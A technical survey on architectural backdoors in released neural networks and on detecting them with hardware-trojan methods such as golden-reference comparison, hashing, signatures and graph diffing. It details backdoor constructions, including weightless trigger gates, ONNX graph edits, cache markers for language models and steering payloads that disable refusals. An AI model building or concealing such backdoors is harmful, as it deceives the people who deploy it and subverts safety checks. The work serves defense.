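# Detecting architecture-level backdoors in released neural networks with hardware trojan methods

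## Hardware trojans, model graphs and what an auditor can see

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. The designer chooses the operations and their order, and training on examples sets the constants in them, called weights. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can create an architectural backdoor without changing the weights, by adding a few operations that detect the trigger and change the output when it is present.

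Chip makers face a similar problem. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, usually dormant until some rare condition occurs, and engineers have worked on detecting such changes for about twenty years. In *Neural Trojans*, an early paper to draw the parallel, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) compared buying a trained network from a vendor to buying a circuit design, then studied trojans in the weights. For a trojan in the network's topology, meaning its pattern of operations and connections, they wrote that "existing hardware Trojan detection approaches can be applied". They did not test this. Their guess is plausible, but whether it holds depends on how much a downloaded model has in common with a chip design.

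### What a released model contains

A released artifact is the set of files that a user downloads to run a model. It always includes weights, nearly always includes settings such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and only sometimes includes a description of the model's operations.

A small network that computes f(x) = φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)) shows the difference between weights and model graph. Here x is the input, the weights W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers, and φ is a simple function such as "replace negative numbers with zero". The model graph is a directed graph whose nodes are the operations (multiply, apply φ, multiply, apply φ) and whose edges carry each result to the operation that uses it next. Ordinary training changes W₁ and W₂ but not the graph.

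Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing models, and its guide *Loading models* makes the same distinction between architecture and weights. The architecture is the model's skeleton, and a checkpoint is a set of weights for it. In the company's Transformers library, one code file defines the layers and their mathematics, and another supplies the settings. The model built from these files has random weights, so it is useless until the user loads a checkpoint.

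Many downloads contain a model's weights but not its computation graph. A file in safetensors, the default format on Hugging Face, consists of a short header that describes arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). GGUF, another common format for language models, stores the weights along with settings, a vocabulary, a chat template and the name of an architecture, such as "llama". The program that opens the file has to supply the operations for that architecture. The copy of the GGUF specification that Debian distributes still lists storing the graph in the file as a "future extension". An attacker who controls only a file in one of these formats therefore cannot add an operation to the graph. The graph is in a shared software library, so auditing it requires auditing the library.

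Other releases include code that defines their own operations. A designer who invents a new way of encoding word positions, for example, must ship the program that applies it, because no existing library contains it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. This is only a rough guide to how many releases carry their own graph, because the count includes repositories whose custom code only splits text into pieces or reads settings, and it would miss a release that stores its graph in a data file and needs no code. Models with custom code can be well known. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 led to many derived models.

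An auditor can see a model's graph most clearly when the file stores it outright, as in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that holds the graph together with the weights. The ONNX specification defines the graph as an ordered list of nodes, each of which calls one operator, such as a matrix product or a comparison. Every value has a name, and an edge exists wherever a node's output is named as an input to a later node. The graph cannot contain cycles. The weights are stored as named constants, called initializers. Operators for branches and loops hold inner graphs in their nodes' attributes, so an auditor who reads only the top level of a model with these operators will miss part of it. According to ONNX's *Introduction to the IR*, these inner graphs can also use values from the surrounding graph without declaring them as inputs.

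### Backdoors in data, weights and architecture

In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) sort backdoors by where the attacker plants them. In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples containing the trigger to the training set, often with false labels, and the network learns the malicious behaviour along with its intended task. In a weight backdoor, the attacker edits the weights directly or trains them further towards a malicious goal. Both kinds end up in the weights, so an auditor who has only the released files cannot tell them apart by location. An architectural backdoor is in the model's graph, which retraining does not change. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset every weight in a backdoored image classifier and retrained it on clean images. The architectural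 backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time, while the success rate of an ordinary weight-based backdoor fell below 2%.

It is unclear how often attackers use architectural backdoors outside the laboratory. Protect AI's Guardian, a commercial scanner, has flagged structures that resemble them in public model files, but when Childress and colleagues wrote, nobody had publicly shown that any of those structures could be triggered.

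### Where a hardware trojan enters

The trigger of a hardware trojan is the input pattern or internal condition that activates it. The trigger detector is the circuitry that checks for the trigger, though hardware engineers often call this circuitry "the trigger" as well. The payload is what the trojan does once activated, such as corrupting a result, leaking a secret key or shutting the chip down. A trojan with a rare trigger is hard to find by testing. If the detector compares 32 wires with one fixed pattern of ones and zeros, a random test value matches it about once in 4.3 billion tries. An infected device can therefore pass a normal functional test, as Clements and Lao (2018) note in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*.

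Engineers describe a chip in several forms on its way to production. The most relevant here is the netlist, which lists the circuit's gates (tiny circuits that compute functions such as AND and NOT) and the wires between them. The netlist of a large modern chip has hundreds of millions or billions of gates. Most companies buy ready-made design blocks from other vendors, combine them with their own circuits, and send the finished design to an outside factory. A trojan can be introduced in a purchased block or at the factory.

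If a dishonest factory alters a chip after the design is complete, the company that ordered it still has the original design. If the company trusts that design, it can serve as a golden reference, which is a copy of the design or chip that is trusted to contain no trojan. The buyer of a block has never had a clean version if a dishonest vendor altered it before the sale. In *Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan*, Alanwar, Aboelnaga and colleagues (2016) call comparison with a golden design the most common way to find trojans, but add that purchased blocks have no golden design to compare with.

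The purchased block is the closer parallel to a downloaded model, with one qualification. Alanwar and colleagues treat purchased blocks as black boxes whose details the vendor hides, and nobody could say that of an ONNX file. But vendors also deliver blocks as netlists. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, describe this as standard practice for companies without factories of their own, and they build their threat model on it: a malicious vendor or outside design house inserts the trojan, and the defender receives the complete netlist and no golden reference. Put "model graph" for "netlist" and that is very nearly the position of someone who has just downloaded a model. (A finished processor bought off the shelf, where the buyer has neither the design nor a reference, is more like a model that users can reach only through a website.)

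### How far the two match

In the table, a tensor is an array of numbers, and a tensor operator is an operation on such arrays.

| Chip | Neural network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Netlist | Model graph | The graph usually has far fewer nodes, and each does far more work |
| Gate | Tensor operator, such as a matrix product or a comparison | A gate combines a few bits; an operator can combine millions of numbers |
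| Wire | Tensor passed between operators | A wire carries a zero or a one |
| Purchased design block | Downloaded model with its graph or code | The block normally comes with a description of its exact function |
| Factory | Compiler or exporter that converts the model for use | The developer can rerun software and compare the results |
| Trigger | Pattern in an image, text or other input | A chip's trigger can also build up over time, for instance in a counter |
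| Payload | Forced label, altered text, or a leak of another user's data | A chip's payload can also do physical damage |
| Golden reference | Trusted original of the same model | The downloader usually has none |

The factory row includes the conversion tools Childress and colleagues describe, which added dormant logic to a clean model during export. The honest developer has a trusted original, but the person who downloads the result does not. Childress and colleagues also describe ImpNet, in which a compromised compiler inserts the logic while turning a model into machine code. If the user does the compiling, the released files can be clean while the program that runs is not, so inspecting the files alone will not find the backdoor.

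Counter-based triggers are another difference between hardware and model graphs, at least for ONNX. The ONNX specification defines a model used for prediction as a stateless function, so the same input should always give the same output, except where operators draw random numbers. A trigger that fires after the thousandth request therefore can't store its count between requests unless the surrounding software feeds some of the model's outputs back in as inputs. A release that includes Python code doesn't have this restriction.

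Four further differences affect nearly every method.

Chips compute with bits, while most neural networks compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 if the subtraction comes first, but 0 if the 1 is first added to −100,000,000, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Two mathematically equal graphs can therefore give different outputs without an attacker being involved. Liu and colleagues also note that users tolerate occasional mistakes from a neural network, so a wrong output is weak evidence of a trojan.

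A released model is easier to inspect than a finished chip. Checking a suspect chip may require grinding it down and photographing it layer by layer, whereas anyone with software that can parse a model file can open it, and an auditor can run the model and record every intermediate value. In ONNX, a model can define its own functions out of simpler operators, but the software that runs the model may substitute its own implementation of a function, in which case the computation differs slightly from the one the auditor read in the file.

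Model files also have no manufacturing variation, because copies of a file are identical bit for bit. Any variation that remains comes from the computer that runs the model. In hardware, two chips from one production line differ slightly in speed and power consumption, and *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) lists this variation, along with measurement noise, among the main limits on finding trojans by measurement.

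The last difference makes a network harder to audit than a chip. An engineer can say what an adder or an encryption circuit should output for any input, but nobody can do this for a table of learned weights. Even for chips, Popryho and colleagues regard formal verification without a golden reference as feasible only where a specification captures all allowed behaviour, a condition that few kinds of design meet. For a neural network, the only specification may be a set of labelled examples and a stated accuracy.

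### The hardware methods and the audit question

Hardware engineers have six main ways of looking for a trojan:

- In comparison with a golden reference, they set the suspect chip or design beside a trusted one and look for differences.
- Equivalence checking is a proof that two designs give the same output on every input.
- Logic testing applies chosen inputs in the hope of activating the trojan and observing a wrong output.
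- Structural analysis searches the netlist for features typical of trojans, such as the unused circuits that *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) mentions.
- Side-channel analysis looks for traces of extra logic in power consumption, timing, heat or electromagnetic emissions.
- Proofs of security properties show that a design obeys a stated rule, for example by information-flow tracking, which labels data and follows the labels to see which inputs can affect which outputs.

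Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) observe in *COVERT* that most existing countermeasures need at least one of a golden chip, full access to the design, or the chance to build in protections during design. The auditor of a released model has full access to the design but not the other two. Popryho and colleagues assume a defender with no simulation traces or physical measurements, whereas the auditor can run a downloaded model as often as they like, on any input, and can remove parts of a copy to see what changes. The auditor lacks a trusted original, a specification, and any knowledge of the trigger.

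The auditor then has to determine, from the released files alone, whether the graph contains logic that changes the model's behaviour on inputs an attacker chooses.

"Logic" here means operations and connections, so the question excludes backdoors that exist only in the weights, however harmful they are. "Changes" implies a comparison with what the model would have done without the added logic, but the auditor has no copy of that model to run. Conditional logic is not suspicious in itself. Many large language models have a small routing layer that uses the input to choose which few sub-networks process each piece of text. A trigger detector also uses the input to decide what happens next, so the auditor needs a basis for telling the two apart.

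## How conditional logic is built into a model graph

An attacker who hides logic in a model graph may not control the weights. In the hardest case for the attacker, the victim takes only the architecture, resets every weight and trains the network on new data. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a backdoor can survive even this, and most later designs build on its design.

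### A detector for a checkerboard

Their worked example is AlexNet, an early image classifier. Its convolutional layers slide small filters across the image, a pooling layer averages the results down to a fixed size, and fully connected layers turn those averages into one score per class. Bober-Irizar and colleagues replaced the pooling layer with a version that has a second input, connected straight to the original image. The new layer pools as before, but it also computes a quantity A from the image and adds it to the result:

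A = avgpool((e^(β·img) − δ)^α) × avgpool((e^(−β·img) − δ)^α)

Here img is the brightness of each pixel, from −1 for black to 1 for white, avgpool takes the average over a 3×3 block, and α, β and δ are fixed numbers. The left factor is large when the block contains white pixels and the right factor when it contains black ones, so the product is large only when the block contains both. With β = δ = 1 and α = 10, the paper's settings for a simpler detector, a 3×3 checkerboard produces about 12,400, solid white about 2.3 and mid-grey exactly 0. The formula tests for extreme contrast rather than a checkerboard pattern, because an average doesn't depend on where the pixels are in the block. A sharp edge between pure black and pure white would produce nearly as much as a checkerboard.

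The network behaves almost like the unmodified version when A is close to zero, but a large A swamps the inputs to the fully connected layers and makes the prediction useless.

The detector needs its own connection to the image because the attacker cannot predict what the convolutional layers will do. No fixed rule can detect a checkerboard once the image has passed through several layers with unknown weights. The detector also cannot use learned weights, since retraining would overwrite them.

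Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The backdoored model classified 80.2% of clean images correctly, but only 10.0% of images with a checkerboard in the corner, the same as random guessing. A model without a backdoor scored 81.4% and 77.8%. These figures are for the best of 50 trained models, tested as the attacker supplied it. To test whether the backdoor survives retraining, the team reset the weights of a backdoored network and trained it again on photographs of twelve celebrities. The checkerboard still cut accuracy about eightfold, to chance level, while two backdoors planted in weights no longer had any effect. In the printed examples, the retrained network labelled every triggered face as Will Smith, an answer the attacker had not chosen.

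The attacker could not choose the target class because every class score in an ordinary output layer depends on the earlier values in the same way, and training decides which score represents which class. The 2022 preprint presented this as a limit of the design. In the version published a year later, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) removed this limit by adding A to a single output score. After retraining from scratch, triggered images went to the chosen class 100% of the time, whichever class it was. They also noted that this change makes the output layer look odd, so a reader of the graph would spot it more easily.

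Training can sometimes remove this kind of logic. If the detector often fires by accident during training, the network can learn a second function equal to the backdoor and subtract it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw something similar when they used an automated search to design the architecture. The search found networks that did slightly worse on triggered images, but the effect was too small to matter, and fine-tuning (further training on new data) removed it within a few passes. They attribute the result to the narrow range of designs the search could reach. Even so, it is weak evidence that a working architectural backdoor is unlikely to arise by accident.

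### Logic gates without weights

The checkerboard formula detects one kind of pattern, and somebody had to invent it by hand. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed both restrictions by building logic gates out of ordinary tensor operators. Their basic gate is NAND, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise:

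NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number and 0 for zero. If a and b are both 1, the sum and the output are 0. In the other three cases, the sum is 1 or 2 and the output is 1. The formula contains no weights, so training cannot alter it.

NAND is enough to build every other gate, and therefore every yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits. Any image or text is a fixed number of bits by the time it reaches the graph, so an attacker can use any trigger they can define exactly, from a sticker next to a number plate to a particular sentence. Hardware engineers rely on the same fact when they build processors from a few types of gate. A graph with this kind of detector contains a small netlist written in tensor operators.

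The detector can use other formulas. Langford and colleagues randomly searched combinations of four weightless operations and found 1,067 that compute NAND exactly and 7,709 that approximate it.

Some detectors give a weak signal even when the trigger is absent, as the checkerboard formula does for solid white. Langford and colleagues call these faint detections and show how to sharpen them. Suppose a rough detector d(x) takes the value v whenever the trigger is present. They define

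d\*(x) = (1 − ReLU(d(x) − v))^α × (1 − ReLU(v − d(x)))^α

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If d(x) equals v, both factors are 1. If d(x) misses v by 0.1 and α is 50, the result is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.005. (The rough detector must stay within 2 of v, or the powers grow instead of shrinking. Rescaling it first takes care of that.)

They then multiply a clean classifier f by the complement of the sharpened detector, giving f\*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d\*(x)). On a triggered input every output is zero, whatever the weights are. Multiplying by zero also blocks the gradient, the signal training uses to adjust each weight, so training on triggered examples cannot teach the network to work around them. This backdoor's survival follows from the algebra, while the survival of the checkerboard backdoor was shown by experiment.

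By the same reasoning, the backdoor should leave no trace in the weights. As long as the trigger never occurs in the training data, the added logic changes no output or gradient. Langford and colleagues checked this by fixing the random seed, switching off operations whose results vary from run to run, and training networks with and without backdoors. The final weights were identical bit for bit. An audit that examines only the weights therefore cannot find this type of backdoor.

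Faint detectors are an exception, because their small errors lead training to different weights. A user would hardly notice the difference without a clean copy trained in the same way. An attacker can also add the logic after training. Langford and colleagues trained a clean ResNet18, a common image classifier, to 92.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and loaded its weights into backdoored graphs. Perfect detectors did not reduce accuracy, while in the worst case a faint detector reduced it to 90.76%.

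### Twelve types

According to Langford and colleagues, every architectural backdoor must detect a trigger, carry the signal to a later point in the network and use it there. They distinguish two ways of detecting the trigger, three ways of carrying the signal and two kinds of goal, which makes twelve types of backdoor.

| Choice | Option | What the added logic does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Operator-based | Finds the trigger using operators alone, with no stored values |
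| | Constant-based | Compares the input with fixed values stored in the graph |
| Path | Separate | Carries the signal along its own edges, apart from the network's normal computation |
| | Shared | Alters the data that the network's own layers process, so that they carry the signal |
| | Interleaved | Leaves and rejoins the normal computation several times, with several partial detectors |
| Goal | Targeted | Produces a result that the attacker chose |
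| | Untargeted | Ruins the result |

They built all twelve and trained them on CIFAR-10. Each had an attack success rate of 100% and did not reduce accuracy on clean images. (Childress and colleagues attribute a figure of 96.2% to this work, for retraining on the much larger ImageNet collection, but it is not among the paper's figures for the twelve types.) Most are small, with a median of nine extra lines in the model's definition. Combining a shared path with a targeted goal is awkward and took more than a hundred lines, because the altered data has to pass through layers whose weights the attacker doesn't know and still come out as the chosen class. The data must therefore already resemble a real example of that class.

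The backdoor's trigger detector must also read what Langford and colleagues call a semantically meaningful representation, meaning data that the attacker can interpret without knowing the trained weights. The raw input, the output of a block whose weights nobody will change, and the network's class scores all qualify. One of their backdoors, in the image classifier GoogLeNet, reads the class scores instead of the image and fires when the image has something in common with three particular classes. An auditor who follows only the edges that leave the input would miss this backdoor.

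Added logic can also serve goals outside the targeted and untargeted categories. Childress and colleagues describe backdoors that copy one user's data into another user's answer when a server processes their requests together.

### A running example

A small example will make the detection methods easier to compare. Let f be an honest text classifier. It receives a sequence x of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented by whole numbers, and returns one score for each possible answer. The answer with the highest score wins. An attacker replaces f with

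g(x) = f(x) + c·d(x)

The trigger detector d(x) is 1 if three given tokens appear at three given positions, and 0 otherwise. The payload c is a list with one number per answer, all zero except the number for the attacker's chosen answer. That number must be large enough to give the chosen answer the highest score. A value of 50 is enough if the normal scores always lie between −20 and 20, because the chosen answer then scores at least 30 and no other can exceed 20.

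The added logic needs about ten nodes. Three select the tokens at the given positions, and three compare them with the stored values. Two multiplications combine the comparisons, so that d(x) is 1 only if all three tokens match. One node then multiplies d(x) by c, and another adds the result to f(x). In the table's terms, this is a constant-based, separate-path, targeted backdoor. It closely resembles the variant that Bober-Irizar and colleagues built by adding their signal to one output score.

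With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about one in 125 trillion random inputs contains the trigger. On all other inputs, c·d(x) is zero. Adding zero is exact even in floating-point arithmetic, so g gives the same scores as f down to the last bit.

Retraining changes f but not d or c. It could undo the backdoor only if the training data included triggered inputs with their correct labels. Training would then lower the score of the attacker's answer on those inputs, and f might eventually learn to cancel c. The multiplicative form that Langford and colleagues use prevents this, but the trigger is so rare that the attacker hardly needs that protection.

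### ShadowLogic and finished models

The attacker in these experiments supplies an architecture, often before anyone has trained it. ShadowLogic, a 2024 technique from the AI security company HiddenLayer, starts instead with a trained model. It edits the model's graph in a format that stores the graph, such as ONNX, and leaves the weights unchanged.

The simplest demonstration uses ResNet and a red square in the corner of a photograph. The added nodes compare each pixel's red, green and blue values with fixed thresholds and output 1 if any pixel passes all three comparisons. The graph multiplies this output by a constant and adds it to the class scores, as in g(x) = f(x) + c·d(x). The modified network classified all eleven photographs with a red square as "tench", a kind of fish, and the eleven originals kept their labels. This shows that the mechanism works, but eleven pairs of pictures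 are too few to estimate how often the backdoor would fire by mistake. The detector accepts a pure red pixel anywhere in the image, so an ordinary photograph of something bright red might trigger it.

HiddenLayer also built backdoors triggered by the model's own predictions. One altered ResNet reports every German shepherd as a Pomeranian. In YOLO, a model that finds objects in video, the added logic checks whether the model has detected a person and a cup in the same scene and, if so, removes the person from the results. A person carrying a mug on camera can trigger this backdoor without anyone altering the image.

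Language models present a difficulty that image classifiers do not, because they produce text one token at a time and run the graph again for each. In HiddenLayer's demonstration on Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, the trigger phrase appears only in the prompt, which the graph receives on its first run. The attacker's reply is a whole sentence and needs many runs. The answer was to store a marker in the cache, a set of intermediate values that the model outputs after each run and receives back at the next. The backdoor has three parts:

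- An input checker compares the prompt's tokens with those of the trigger phrase. It requires each of them to appear somewhere, in any order.
- A cache checker looks for the marker, which also records how much of the attacker's sentence the model has already produced.
- An output editor selects either the model's own next token or the next token of the attacker's sentence.

The cache also gives added logic in an ONNX graph the memory that a counting trigger needs, at least within one conversation.

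HiddenLayer stated that these backdoors persist through fine-tuning. Two of its researchers, Ring and Divyanshu (2025), later tested the claim in *Persistent Backdoors* on a small network that detects people in camera images. They compared a graph backdoor with a conventional one planted by training on mislabelled images, using a red square as the trigger for both.

| Model | Correct on clean images | Triggered images that got the attacker's answer |
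|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Weight backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

The first row suggests that the weight backdoor disappeared, since a model with no backdoor gives the attacker's answer just as often. Ring and Divyanshu describe its strength as having more than halved. The graph backdoor also kept working when they converted the model from PyTorch code to ONNX and then to TensorRT, a format for fast execution on Nvidia's chips. This is expected because a faithful converter cannot distinguish the operations the designer intended from the others. Ring and Divyanshu had asked ChatGPT to write the backdoored version of the network's code, so the attack takes little expertise.

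### Payloads that steer a model

The payload c in the running example overrides the answer. This works well for a classifier but less well for a chatbot, where an attacker may want to keep the text fluent and relevant and change only its attitude. Several attacks therefore alter the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A crude version adds random noise. Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, built a module from a trigger detector and a noise generator, and found that it survived fine-tuning and retraining.

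Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, used the hidden state to switch off a language model's refusals. The attack relies on Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction in the hidden state largely determines whether a model refuses a harmful request. To find this direction, Schulz and colleagues gave the model 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, averaged the hidden states for each set at every layer, and took the difference at the layer where the two averages were furthest apart. They stored this vector in the ONNX graph and used it to alter the output of the model's normalisation layers once the trigger phrase had appeared. As in the earlier Phi-3 demonstration, a marker in the cache keeps the backdoor active while the model generates text.

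On a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. The detector in these models is as exact as the one in the running example, but the rates are below 100% because the payload only pushes the hidden state in a direction, and the learned weights still determine what the model writes. An auditor therefore can't conclude from one harmless reply to a triggered prompt that the payload is absent.

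The account of the trigger logic is slightly inconsistent. The introduction describes the condition as disguised in a matrix multiplication, but the method section uses ONNX's If operator, which makes the branch visible to anyone who lists the graph's operators.

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, applied the idea to models that handle images and text together. They changed the hidden state h at one chosen layer to

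h + s·T(x)

where T(x) is the trigger detector and s is a fixed steering vector. The vector is again a difference of averages, s = λ(μ_A − μ_B). Here μ_A is the average hidden state over prompts that show the behaviour the attacker wants, μ_B is the average over ordinary prompts, and λ sets the strength. For one of the attacks, 32 pairs of prompts were enough.

Their detector has no branch and no comparison operator. Adapting a construction from Langford and colleagues, they compute

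T(x) = max σ(100·(0.5 − |z − τ|))

where z is the number of each token in the prompt, τ is the number of the trigger token, and σ is the sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. Token numbers are whole, so z either equals τ or differs from it by at least 1. A match gives σ(50), which is practically 1. Anything else gives at most σ(−50), about 2 × 10⁻²², and rounding normally wipes out even that when the model adds it to the hidden state. The maximum then makes T(x) equal to 1 if the trigger token occurs anywhere in the prompt. A smooth formula can therefore act as an exact yes-or-no test, and an auditor who searches only for branches and comparisons will not find it.

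Briglia and colleagues used this design for very different purposes. To make models refuse innocent questions about pictures, they inserted the trigger word "image" into each question. Qwen3-VL then refused every time on two test sets, and LLaVA-1.5 refused 98.7% and 99.8% of the time. Accuracy on clean questions did not change. With another steering vector, both models judged every harmful picture in two collections to be harmless. ("Image" is a word that many users would type by chance, so a real attacker would probably pick something rarer.)

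For image generators, the trigger was the word "of" spelled with the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks the same as the Latin one. On ordinary captions, it raised the share of violent pictures from 0% to 91.4% in FLUX.1, but only to 27.0% in the older Stable Diffusion 2.1. Briglia and colleagues suggest that more capable text encoders, which turn the prompt into numbers, amplify the steering.

Steering can also make a model noticeably less accurate. The researchers steered an image search model to replace pictures of men with pictures of women. At the setting they judged best, women's share of the top results rose from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the share of searches that returned the correct picture first fell from 34.8% to 11.7%. A user who triggered this backdoor might well notice that the search had become worse without knowing the cause.

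Steering payloads, unlike the gates of Langford and colleagues, are probably not guaranteed to survive retraining. The detector T(x) has no learned weights, so it will keep firing. But the attacker computes s from the hidden states of one trained model, and the same direction would probably represent something else after training from scratch. Fine-tuning changes a model much less, and Schulz and colleagues think their backdoor would plausibly survive it, though they did not test this.

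## The case for comparing a release with a trusted original

An architectural backdoor always adds something to a model's graph or rewires it, so an auditor who has the original graph can look for the change by comparing the two. This comparison requires less knowledge of the attack than any other method, because the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, guess what the attacker wanted or decide what suspicious logic looks like.

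The method needs an original that the auditor trusts, and some auditors have one. A developer can check what a conversion tool did to a model, and a company can check the copy on its servers against the copy it approved.

### Checking a chip against its layout

A company that orders chips from an outside factory keeps the layout, a file that records the type and position of every standard cell. A standard cell is a ready-made block of a few transistors that computes a simple function such as NAND. Engineers can check a finished chip by photographing its cells and comparing the pictures with the layout, or with pictures of a trusted "golden" chip.

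Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested the comparison by checking four chips, from successive generations of manufacturing technology, against their layouts. A red team made ten changes for each chip, adding cells where there should have been only filler and replacing some cells with others. A blue team had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were. The red team altered the layouts because nobody could rework the finished chips, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The test is still fair because a comparison shows only that two things differ, not which of them is malicious. An auditor can therefore trust the result only as far as they trust the original, and Puschner and colleagues assume from the start that the layout is benign.

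The blue team milled and etched away the back of each chip until the cells were exposed, then took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope. Software stitched the pictures together, aligned them with the layout and cut out an image of each cell. Where the layout had only filler, the software checked for the bright dots of vias, the vertical connections that a working cell needs. It compared each of the remaining cells with a reference picture of the same cell type.

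| Chip generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The 517 false alarms amount to one in about 6,600 cells, few enough for a person to look at each one. Dust and debris caused many of them. (The team's slides also give the mix as six added and four replaced cells per chip. The table follows their results.)

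All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, so poor image quality may have been the only cause. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-analysed the same images. They averaged many images of each cell type and compared the positions of the vias, which eliminated the misses on all four chips and reduced false alarms on three. But in every chip generation they also found pairs of cells that look the same, or nearly the same, and compute different functions. Most are opposites, such as XOR and XNOR. They swapped such cells in a small processor core to build a backdoor that raises an attacker's privileges and that this kind of imaging does not reveal.

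Some trojans change only the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), advanced imaging can reveal these in theory, but this is extremely difficult for a large modern design. Imaging also destroys the chip, so a company can check only a sample of what it bought.

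### File hashes

Comparing model files is far easier than comparing chips, since nobody has to destroy a sample or tell a changed cell from a speck of dust. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash of a download matches the one the developer published, the auditor can treat the download as identical to the developer's file, including the graph, the weights and every constant.

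In the running example, the hash of the backdoored classifier g differs from that of the honest classifier f, however rare the trigger is.

However, a hash shows only whether two files are identical. It changes if somebody edits a description field, fine-tunes the model or exports it with a newer tool, and a mismatch does not show whether the cause is an edited comment or ten extra nodes.

Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the full ONNX graph definition, not only the weights. They also propose a public registry of graph hashes for verified releases, so that organisations could check their own copies. Ordinary fine-tuning does not change the operations, so a hash of the graph without its trained weights could serve for many fine-tuned versions of a popular model, an advantage they do not discuss.

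### Signatures

An attacker who can replace a model file on a website may also be able to replace the hash published beside it. Digital signatures address this problem. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main standard for signing models, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing tool lists all the files in a release with their hashes and signs the whole list, so verification fails if anybody later changes a listed file. Developers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's identity. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log, where developers can look for releases they did not authorise.

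NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that signs each model automatically during upload. However, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that signing a whole release is rare on open model hubs, and that developers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out others, such as wrapper code and templates. If a release defines its graph in a Python file and the signature covers only the weights, an attacker can add an architectural backdoor's trigger detector to the Python file without invalidating the signature.

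Conversion leaves another gap, because a signature on the original model does not cover a converted copy. Many people run quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits. An independent party could close the gap by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether publishers disclose enough to do this. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded the compiler and processor settings used. They also tried to recreate the quantised files from four of the repositories. They could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format from the published information alone. Once they supplied two undisclosed settings, seven of the eight files they attempted matched bit for bit. GGUF files contain no graph to tamper with, but ONNX files do, and a signature on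 the original model does not cover an ONNX export either.

Even a signature that covers every file shows only who released the files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show that they are clean, because a dishonest publisher can sign g as validly as an honest one signs f. Liu and Tsai make the same point about a dishonest quantiser. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out three levels of signing, from basic signatures, through records of which model came from which, to structured statements that software can check against a company's rules. The two higher levels add information about a model's history that would help an auditor find the right original, but this information still consists of the signer's own statements.

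### Comparing two graphs

If the hashes differ for a legitimate reason, the auditor can compare the graphs themselves. The comparison program must first match the nodes in one graph to those in the other. Node names are unreliable for this because exporters choose them freely, so the program can instead give each node a fingerprint by hashing its operator, its settings and the fingerprints of its inputs, in order. ONNX lists nodes in order of computation, so the program can compute every fingerprint in one pass. Two nodes then have the same fingerprint only if everything upstream of them is the same.

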